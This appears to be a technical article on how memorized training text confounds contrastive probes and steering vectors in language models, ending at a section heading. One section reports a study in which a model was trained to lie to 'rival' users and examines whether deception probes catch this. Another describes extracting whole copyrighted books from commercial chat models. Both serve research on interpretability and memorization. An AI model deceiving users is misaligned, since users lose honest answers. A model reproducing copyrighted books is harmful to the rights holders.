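# How memorized training text confounds contrastive probes and steering vectors

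## Contrast sets, directions and the ways a model can know a text

A contrast set is two groups of texts meant to differ in one concept. Researchers run both groups through a language model, compare the numbers the model computes for each, and treat the difference as the model's representation of the concept. They have used this method to look for representations of truth, refusal, sycophancy and social bias. It works only if the two groups differ in nothing else that affects those numbers. Memorized text, meaning training text that a model can reproduce verbatim or nearly so, can violate that condition.

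A contrast set for "formal permission" might use the MIT license, a short software license that begins "Permission is hereby granted", as its positive side. The negative side might be a newly written text of the same length and legal tone that begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A direction fitted to this pair might measure permission, but it could just as well measure whether the model was trained on the text, since the license is all over the web and the refusal is new.

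Rupa and Andy (2026) built this pair in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* to look for memorization, and the small model Pythia-70M recites the license almost word for word. The two texts therefore work equally well as a contrast in permission and as a contrast in memorization, and nothing in the pair favors either reading. Statisticians call this aliasing, which occurs when two properties vary together so completely in a dataset that the data can't be used to distinguish them.

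The license is an ordinary example. In an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the model OLMo-2-1B received the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and completed the next 25 verbatim for many of them, especially licenses. More broadly, the direction may partly reflect familiarity, meaning any trace left in the model by a text, name or phrasing seen in training, including traces too weak for verbatim recall.

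### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The numbers it computes while processing a text are its activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of how activations build up. Each token starts as a vector, every layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

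A direction is a vector in this space along which a property is thought to vary. Every layer adds its output to the same sum, so many properties share the space, and a text's position reflects all of them.

To find a direction, researchers must first pick a layer and a token. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used layer 13 of LLaMA-13B and the period at the end of each statement, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

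### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference-of-means vector. Average the activations on the positive side, average them on the negative side, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h(x_j^-)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for text $x$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. Suppose activations had only two dimensions. If the positive texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), their mean is (4, 2). If the negative texts have activations (1, 2) and (1, 0), their mean is (1, 1). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives the vector (3, 1).

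A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The usual version, logistic regression, computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ comes close to 1 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones. The direction is $w$.

The two recipes can produce different directions. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated property lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to cancel the interference, which helps it classify, while the difference of means still points along truth. That advantage depends on the unrelated property varying independently of the label. In the license pair, familiarity correlates with the label, so both recipes include it in their directions,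 with a weight that depends on the data.

The third recipe uses no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the final word alone no longer separates them. Then it looks for a probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two texts make this loss small:

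$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't add up to one. The second penalizes outputs that favor neither statement. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give a loss of 0.25. The loss is the same if every answer flips, so CCS finds an axis without identifying which end is "true".

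Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would satisfy CCS's consistency test.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) refuted that reasoning by proving that any yes-or-no property of the questions, including whether the model has memorized them, can satisfy the loss perfectly. If $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0 for every question with the property, and the values are swapped for every question without it, both terms of the loss are zero.

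The proof shows that these probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also trained probes. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment dropped to 50%, and many CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting point, sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. The CCS loss gives no more protection against a probe that detects memorized passages than against one that detects an added word.

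### Reading and steering with a direction

Researchers read a model by taking the dot product of the direction with the activations of a new text. With the vector (3, 1) from above, a text at (4, 0) scores 12. The positive texts in the contrast set score 10 and 18, and the negative texts score 5 and 3, so the new text looks positive. Each token has its own activations, so scoring a whole text also requires a rule for getting one score from many tokens. *Dialz*, a software toolkit for this work (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), can use the average score over tokens, the final token's score or the highest token score.

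To steer a model, add the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a vector used this way is a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) derives one from a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over hundreds of diverse pairs to reduce noise. Averaging removes quirks that differ from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that every pair shares. If every positive text is famous and every negative text is new, adding more pairs will not remove that difference.

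Adding a difference-of-means vector with $\alpha = 1$ moves the mean activation of the negative texts exactly onto that of the positive texts. The vector therefore includes every difference between the two means, whether or not it is part of the intended concept. Researchers often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does, which shows whether any vector of that length would have changed the output. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept from that of familiarity, because a random vector is unlikely to contain much of either.

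Steering can work well despite this. Siddique and colleagues built a vector from 500 sentence pairs about racial stereotypes and applied it to Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4o rated the stereotyping in the model's answers on a ten-point scale. The vector lowered the score from 7.1 to 2.2, while a written request for fairness lowered it to 5.0. However, in a larger comparison on Google's Gemma-2 models, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting steered better than any vector, though difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept.

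### Perplexity and AUC

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, per token. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. Rupa and Andy report log-probabilities for Pythia-70M that correspond to perplexities of about 1.9 for the MIT license and about 43 for a Wikipedia passage on the Python language.

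AUC measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three positive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the positive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance level is 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the score separates the groups almost perfectly but in reverse, with negative examples scoring higher.

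The two measures together can quickly reveal a possible confound. For most of their work on Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy kept only pairs whose memorized text had a perplexity below about 7.4 and whose control was above about 20, so perplexity alone separates the two sides with an AUC of 1. That suited their study of memorization, but someone who labeled the same texts "permission" and "refusal" would get the same AUC from perplexity, with no representation of permission involved.

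### Five senses of knowing a text

"The model knows this text" can mean that the text was in the training data, that the model can recite it, that the model finds it probable, that the model knows its subject, or that its format is familiar. People often conflate these meanings, but in practice some can be true of a text when others are false.

A text can be in the training data without the model being able to recite it. The standard test is extraction, which means getting a model to output training text, usually by giving it the opening words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that they would produce the next 50 exactly. This is a strict test, since a model that assigns each correct token a 90% probability has only a 0.5% chance of getting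 all 50 right. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the novel *Sandman Slim*. About 91% of *Harry Potter* was extractable with at least a 1% chance of an exact match, compared with 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*.

So even if a model can't recite a text, the text may still have been in its training data. Membership inference is the separate problem of estimating, from a model's behavior or activations, whether a text was in that data. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items in the training data.

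A model's ability to recite a text does not quite prove that the text was in its training data either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed from a training set every exact copy of the sequences a model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of those sequences, because near-duplicates had survived the filter and some sequences followed a pattern.

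A model may recite a text and still assign low probability to the same words elsewhere, because recitation depends on the words that come before. Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer on a sentence ending in "Orion is 88492" until it produced the number with probability 1.000. Without the preceding words, the model should give 88492 about the same probability as any other five digits. A contrast set that quotes the middle of a memorized document may therefore contain less text the model can recite than its builder expects.

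A model can assign high probability to text without knowing anything about its subject. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes sequences like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model can continue correctly without having seen them, because it only needs to know how to count.

A model can know a subject even when the text about it is in an unfamiliar format. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typos, translated them, or reordered them into "Yoda speak". On the unaltered statements, probes for truth in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the rewording raised perplexity, and on a multiple-choice benchmark it fell even for questions the model answers correctly. The probes thus became much less reliable on unfamiliar wording even when the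 model knew the fact.

Finally, a text can have a familiar format without being in the training data. The newly written refusal of permission, for example, reads like many other licenses. Cooper and colleagues found a mixed case in a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. The only substantial passage they could extract was the copyright notice, boilerplate that also appeared in other books in the training data.

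The texts in the license pair match in two of the five senses and differ in the other three. Both are about permission and both have the format of a license, but only one was in the training data, only one can be recited, and only one is highly probable. Other contrast sets have less obvious mismatches. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the positive texts for each concept and took the negative texts from the Gemma model under study. Neither side is memorized, but the negative texts are the model's own writing, so it presumably assigns them higher probability.

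The problem can arise even with single sentences. Siddique and colleagues tested a direction for hallucination on pairs such as "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", and the false sentences scored higher, as they should. But people have also written the true sentence many times. Any such direction could follow the concept, familiarity or a mixture of the two, so we need a measurement that can distinguish these possibilities.

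## How familiarity enters a fitted direction

A model of activations with only two properties, the concept and familiarity, is enough to calculate how much of each ends up in a fitted direction. It also explains how a direction that mostly follows familiarity can pass the usual probe checks.

### The two-factor model

Write the activation of a text as

$$h = c\,u + f\,v + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the concept and $v$ is the direction of familiarity. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The number $c$ is how far the concept moves a text along $u$, and $f$ is how far familiarity moves it along $v$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise with a variance of 1 along each direction. Averaging over many texts cancels the noise, so the difference of means is

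$$\Delta c\,u + \Delta f\,v$$

where $\Delta c$ is the average $c$ of the positive texts minus the average $c$ of the negative texts, and $\Delta f$ is the same difference for $f$.

Suppose the concept adds $2u$ and memorization adds $3v$. If the language model has memorized every positive text and no negative text, as in the license pair, the positive mean is $2u + 3v$ and the negative mean is zero, so the vector is also $2u + 3v$. Its length is $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. The vector's cosine is 2/3.61 = 0.55 with the concept and 3/3.61 = 0.83 with familiarity, so it is much closer to familiarity than to the concept the researcher would name it after.

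Taking the dot product of the vector with each possible kind of text gives these average scores:

| Kind of text | Average activation | Average score | In the contrast set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, memorized | $2u + 3v$ | 13 | Yes |
| Negative, memorized | $3v$ | 9 | No |
| Positive, novel | $2u$ | 4 | No |
| Negative, novel | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The vector separates the contrast set well, with average scores of 13 and 0, but it ranks a memorized negative text above a novel positive one. With noise in the individual scores, the AUC is 0.995 on texts like those in the contrast set, but falls to 0.16, far below chance, when the positive texts are novel and the negative texts are memorized.

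The familiarity term vanishes if the model has memorized the same share of examples on both sides. Whether that share is a tenth or all of them, $\Delta f$ is zero and the vector is $2u$. A crossed design, which includes every combination of the two properties, can achieve this balance on purpose.

### What a few exceptions change

Few real contrast sets are as lopsided as the license pair. Suppose the model has memorized 80% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones. Then $\Delta f$ is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the difference of means is $2u + 2.4v$. Its cosine with the concept direction rises only from 0.55 to 0.64.

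A different recipe does better here. The Fisher discriminant divides the difference of means by the within-class variance, which measures how much texts with the same label differ from one another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write it as

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes, averaged over both. In the two-factor model this means dividing each term by the variance along its own direction.

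Along $u$ the variance is 1, because only noise separates texts with the same label. Along $v$ the positive texts also differ in whether the model has memorized them. Memorization shifts four fifths of them by 3, which adds 9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.44 to the noise variance of 1, for a total of 2.44. The negative texts have a variance of 1, so the average of the two is 1.72. The discriminant is therefore $2u + (2.4/1.72)v$, or about $2u + 1.4v$, and its cosine with the concept is 0.82.

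The exceptions reduce the familiarity term in the difference of means only by lowering the average. In the discriminant they also increase the variance by which that term is divided, so the same few texts count twice. The table gives the cosine with the concept for different shares of memorized positive texts:

| Positive texts memorized | Difference of means | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
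| 95% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The first row shows complete aliasing, where texts with the same label don't differ in familiarity. The variance is therefore 1 along both directions, and dividing by it changes nothing. Reweighting these texts can't separate the two properties, because every text has both or neither.

A stronger familiarity effect widens the gap between the two methods. If memorization adds 10 instead of 3, with 80% of the positive texts memorized, the cosine falls to 0.24 for the difference of means but rises to 0.91 for the discriminant. The discriminant improves because the unmemorized positive texts now differ more clearly from the memorized ones.

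Even with a cosine of 0.82, the discriminant only brings the scores of novel positive texts and memorized negative texts roughly level. With 80% memorized and the original effect of 3, they average 4 and 4.2 respectively.

The discriminant is also hard to compute for a real language model. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, $\Sigma_W$ has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions, and researchers estimate it from fewer texts than that, so the estimate has no inverse. They fix this by adding a constant to the variance in every direction. A larger constant brings the result closer to the plain difference of means. In the 80% example, adding a constant equal to the average variance, 1.36, lowers the cosine with the concept from 0.82 to 0.74.

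### Why the usual checks miss the problem

More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but its expected value is still $2u + 3v$. In the fully aliased set, noise gives each coefficient of the vector a standard error of about 0.14 with 100 texts on each side and about 0.014 with 10,000.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured a similar effect in directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then applied all 36 pairings to the same tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. Someone using only one pair would have seen near-perfect agreement between halves of the data and could have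 mistaken it for evidence about the concept.

Careful pairing doesn't necessarily help either. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that subtracting paired examples isolates the behavior because it cancels whatever the pair shares. Subtraction does remove shared features, such as the topic and format of two licenses, but it isolates the behavior only if nothing else differs within the pairs. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sides often also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or task framing. The two sides can also differ in familiarity, which is harder to spot because two texts can match on every visible feature while only one of them was in the training data.

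The most common evidence for a probe is high accuracy on held-out texts, which were not used to fit it. If these texts come from the same collection as the fitting texts, they have the same aliasing. In the fully aliased example, the pure concept direction $u$ has an AUC of 0.92 on such texts, the pure familiarity direction $v$ has 0.98, and the mixture $2u + 3v$ has 0.995. A researcher who tries several probes and keeps the most accurate one will therefore choose a contaminated direction over the correct one. On texts where memorization is independent of the concept, the mixture drops to 0.68 and $u$ stays at 0.92.

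Even a balanced test can miss a familiarity term that is smaller than the concept term. Klein (2026) proves this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let $T$ be 1 if a text has the target concept and 0 if not, and define $N$ the same way for an unwanted property. Texts with the concept get 1 on the score $T$ and either 1 or 1.5 on the score $T + 0.5N$. Texts without it get 0 on the first score and either 0 or 0.5 on the second. Both scores rank every text with the concept above every text without it, so both have an AUC of 1, but only the second changes with the unwanted property.

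Klein found the same thing in real probes, using biographies of surgeons and nurses and two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, gender matched occupation 90% of the time, with surgeons mostly men and nurses mostly women. On Qwen, 65 of 70 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Yet changing only the gender in a biography moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe.

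A fitted direction can pick up a property that has no natural connection to the intended concept. In Amazon reviews, words such as "I" and "my" are about as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. Klein selected training reviews so that first-person wording matched negative sentiment 90% of the time, and the resulting sentiment probes responded to that wording. Adding or removing a first-person reference typically moved the score by 12% to 17% of the gap between the classes. Training on reviews without the correlation removed most of the effect. A contrast set can likewise create a link between permission and familiarity that doesn't exist in legal writing as a whole.

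Finally, agreement between directions fitted by different methods is little reassurance, because the methods should agree under complete aliasing. In the example, the difference of means and the discriminant are both $2u + 3v$. Logistic regression converges on the same direction if the noise is Gaussian, because Marks and Tegmark proved that it matches the discriminant when data is unlimited and both classes have equal covariance.

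With few texts and many dimensions, a lightly penalized logistic probe instead approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that such a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept alone classifies every training example correctly. It does so if the feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, because combining the feature with the concept then widens the gap.

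Removing the noise from the example shows why. Separating the classes along $u$ leaves a gap of 2, while separating them along $2u + 3v$ leaves a gap of 3.6, so the maximum-margin probe points along the mixture. Adding one novel positive text at $2u$ reduces the widest possible gap to 2, which only $u$ achieves. Noise blurs this result in practice, but the example shows that one text that breaks the pattern can help more than another thousand that follow it.

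### Perfect aliasing in truth probes

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies complete aliasing in probes meant to detect deception. The confounding property in that paper is the answer a task calls for rather than familiarity, but the algebra is the same.

Jayabahu set up a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. Each trial therefore has two labels, the true bit and the prescribed answer, which match only when the user is an ally.

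Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. Replacing the true bits with the prescribed answers would not change a single training label, so the "truth probe" and the "prescribed-answer probe" are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, every example that is positive under one label is negative under the other, so any pair of examples that the probe ranks correctly for one label is in the wrong order for the other. Hence

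$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

This follows from the labels alone, whatever the language model computes. Jayabahu checked it in 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival on every trial evaluated. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, across three training runs. By the identity above, the same probe has an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The true bit was still linearly decodable from the same activations, since a second probe, fitted on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as its label, had an AUC of 1.000 for truth. A researcher who saw only the first probe's AUC for truth could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned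 to hide the truth.

The two-factor model offers a simple explanation of the reversal. Let $u$ now stand for truth and $v$ for the prescribed answer, with effects of 2 and 3 as before. The difference of means on ally trials is again $2u + 3v$. On rival trials, a trial with a true bit of 1 has a prescribed answer of 0 and scores 4, while a trial with a true bit of 0 has a prescribed answer of 1 and scores 9. The probe therefore ranks rival trials backward, even though truth contributes to its direction. If truth had the larger effect, the ranking would be correct.

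Both outcomes occurred. Two other models trained on the same game learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on their ally trials predicted the truth on rival trials with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When two properties match perfectly in the data used to fit a probe, that data doesn't determine which one the probe will follow on new data.

Another result shows that a probe can pass validation on ally trials and still fail to track truth on rival trials. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, with 15 wordings of the instruction. On one wording, a probe fitted to that wording and a probe carried over from another both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the fitted probe had an AUC for truth of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had 0.986.

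The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 examples instead of about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In a version where Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model in that version deceived rivals reliably. These limits don't weaken the argument from the labels, because it doesn't depend on the experiments.

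### Where the two-factor model is too simple

In the model, the concept and familiarity have separate effects that add up, but they might interact. Suppose memorized positive texts have an extra component along a third direction $w$, perhaps because the language model processes a passage differently when it can recite it. If the language model has memorized half the texts on each side, the $v$ terms cancel as before, but the difference of means keeps half of the $w$ component. Balancing the contrast set therefore removes the effect of familiarity itself but not the interaction. To find the interaction, researchers would have to measure the concept's effect separately in memorized and novel texts and compare the results.

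The two directions may also overlap. If $u$ and $v$ have a cosine of 0.5, a balanced contrast set still gives the vector $2u$, which points exactly along the concept. But a memorized negative text scores 3 on average, while a novel negative text scores 0 and a novel positive one 4, because moving a text along $v$ also moves it partway along $u$. Klein simulated this in 256 dimensions, with training data in which the two properties were uncorrelated. As the overlap grew, the probes responded much more strongly to the unwanted property, but the accuracy of most probes changed by at most 0.03. Real concepts can overlap this much. In restaurant reviews, Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the directions for opinions of the service and of the food.

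Some concepts, including truth, are correlated with familiarity in the world itself, so choosing other texts may not remove the correlation. In Marks and Tegmark's set of statements about Spanish words, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. Probes trained only to distinguish probable from improbable text classified the truth of those statements accurately. On datasets where true statements tended to be less probable, the same probes did worse than chance, and probes trained on truth generalized better. So the models represented something about truth beyond probability, which the Spanish statements alone could hardly have shown.

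Familiarity is probably also a matter of degree. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations encode how recently in training a model learned something. Even for verbatim memorization, the cutoff is debatable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses an extraction test with 32-token openings and continuations, but questions whether such a strict test defines memorization robustly.

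The formula still works for graded familiarity if the effect is linear, with $\Delta f$ as the difference in average familiarity. Suppose full memorization adds 3, and the positive texts average 60% of that effect while the negative texts average 20%. Then $\Delta f$ is 1.2 and the cosine with the concept is 0.86, even though the model may be unable to recite any of the texts. If the effect is not linear, the mean activations could differ even when average familiarity is equal. This could happen if half the positive texts are famous and half are unknown, while the negative texts are all moderately known.

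## Checking whether the model can recite the text

The familiarity gap $\Delta f$ between the two sides of a contrast set depends on the model, so a researcher can't determine it from the texts alone. Recitation is the easiest part of the gap to measure, using an extraction test on each text. If the model recites one side much more often than the other, a direction fitted to the set will probably contain familiarity.

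### Greedy completion and exact-suffix probability

The test usually involves prompting the model with a 50-token prefix and comparing its output with the next 50 tokens of the text, the suffix. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so it produces a single continuation, which either matches the suffix or doesn't.

Greedy decoding misses some memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The model gets the first 36 tokens of the suffix right, but the correct 37th token is only its second choice. Greedy decoding takes the first choice and never returns to the original text. With the correct token there, the model would have completed the passage, because every later token was its first choice.

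A better measure is the probability of the exact suffix. For suffix tokens $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$ it is

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

We can calculate $q$ without generating any text, by running the model once on the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives the correct tokens. In the Pythia example, $q$ is 16.2%, assuming the model samples each token from its 40 most probable ones, a common setting.

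Since $q$ is the chance of success in one sample, more samples give more chances. Hayes and colleagues call a passage $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent samples include the exact suffix at least once with probability $p$ or higher:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n \ge p$$

With $q = 0.162$, the probability that at least one of ten samples reproduces the suffix is $1 - 0.838^{10} \approx 0.83$, and 17 samples are enough for 95%. A suffix with $q = 0.001$ needs about 3,000 samples to reach 95%.

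Allowing several samples can greatly increase the share of texts a model recites. Pythia's training data includes emails from the company Enron, and Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of the 10,000 that Hayes and colleagues tried with greedy decoding. With unlimited samples, the rate rose to about 9%. A model with that many attempts might also produce the correct suffix by chance, so they ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. Even with a very large number of samples and a required success probability of only 10%, the rate for those emails stayed below 1%, compared with more than 5% for the Enron emails.

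Exact matching also undercounts memorized text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also accepted continuations within five token edits of the true suffix. They tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding completed 0.61% of them exactly, and 1.42% had an exact-suffix probability of at least 0.1%. Counting near-exact suffixes raised the latter figure to 2.57%. In one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a space after a dash pushed the exact suffix below the threshold, although the near-exact versions had a combined probability of at least 78%. A text copied from a different edition or website than the one in the training data can fail an exact test for the same reason.

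### How much models recite, and how unevenly

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied the exact-suffix test along the whole of each book. They took a window of 100 tokens, computed $q$ for its second half, moved the window forward by 10 characters and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if $q$ was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

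One study tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books, half of them chosen at random. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, the collection of pirated books that supplied the texts, but the passages it had memorized covered 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

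Coverage of the same book also varies widely between models. At a stricter threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91% in Llama 3.1 70B, 25% in the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% in Pythia 12B, though all three were trained on Books3. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B, which are about the same size.

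Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover a whole book. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line of *Harry Potter*, and had it continue from its own output using beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

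Memorization also varies within a book. The file of *1984* included an editor's foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B had not memorized. The seven largest models all recited the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that are widespread on the internet. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could recite only four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including one from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

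Commercial chat models can recite books as well. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, reported attempts to extract 13 books from four such models. They measured how much of each book a model reproduced in order and nearly word for word, counting only stretches of at least 100 words. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet they obtained two whole books still in copyright, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, each at 94% or more. For *Harry Potter* the figures were:

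| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Most attempts on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues note that it may still have memorized the rest.

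Outside researchers can't read the activations of these four models, but the results matter for contrast sets. They show that a model can still have whole books memorized after its developer trains it to act as an assistant. Many probing studies use open-weight models with similar training.

### Which texts to suspect

Models are likely to have memorized passages from famous books, well-known speeches and software licenses. They are especially likely to memorize boilerplate. In *Train Once, Answer All*, for example, OLMo-2-1B recited standard copyright notices that programmers paste at the top of source files.

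Popular benchmarks belong on the list too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for memorization by giving a model the first part of a problem and comparing its continuation with the real one. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a test of this kind in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. It completed almost none of the problems published after its training data ended.

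*How Much Is Left Matters* also reports that the R1-Distill models, which were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models, show almost no recall on this test. A recitation rate measured on the base model would therefore be wrong for the fine-tuned one, so the check has to use the exact model version under study.

The check also has to use the exact passage in the contrast set, since a model can fail to memorize some pages of a famous book, and a new text can include a famous quotation that the model has memorized. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Researchers who wanted to use the novel as an example of unmemorized text had to remove the quotations first.

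### When loss and decoding disagree

Some researchers look for memorization by measuring the model's loss on a text (the logarithm of perplexity) instead of asking the model to recite it. A June 2026 study shows that the two methods can give different results for the same text.

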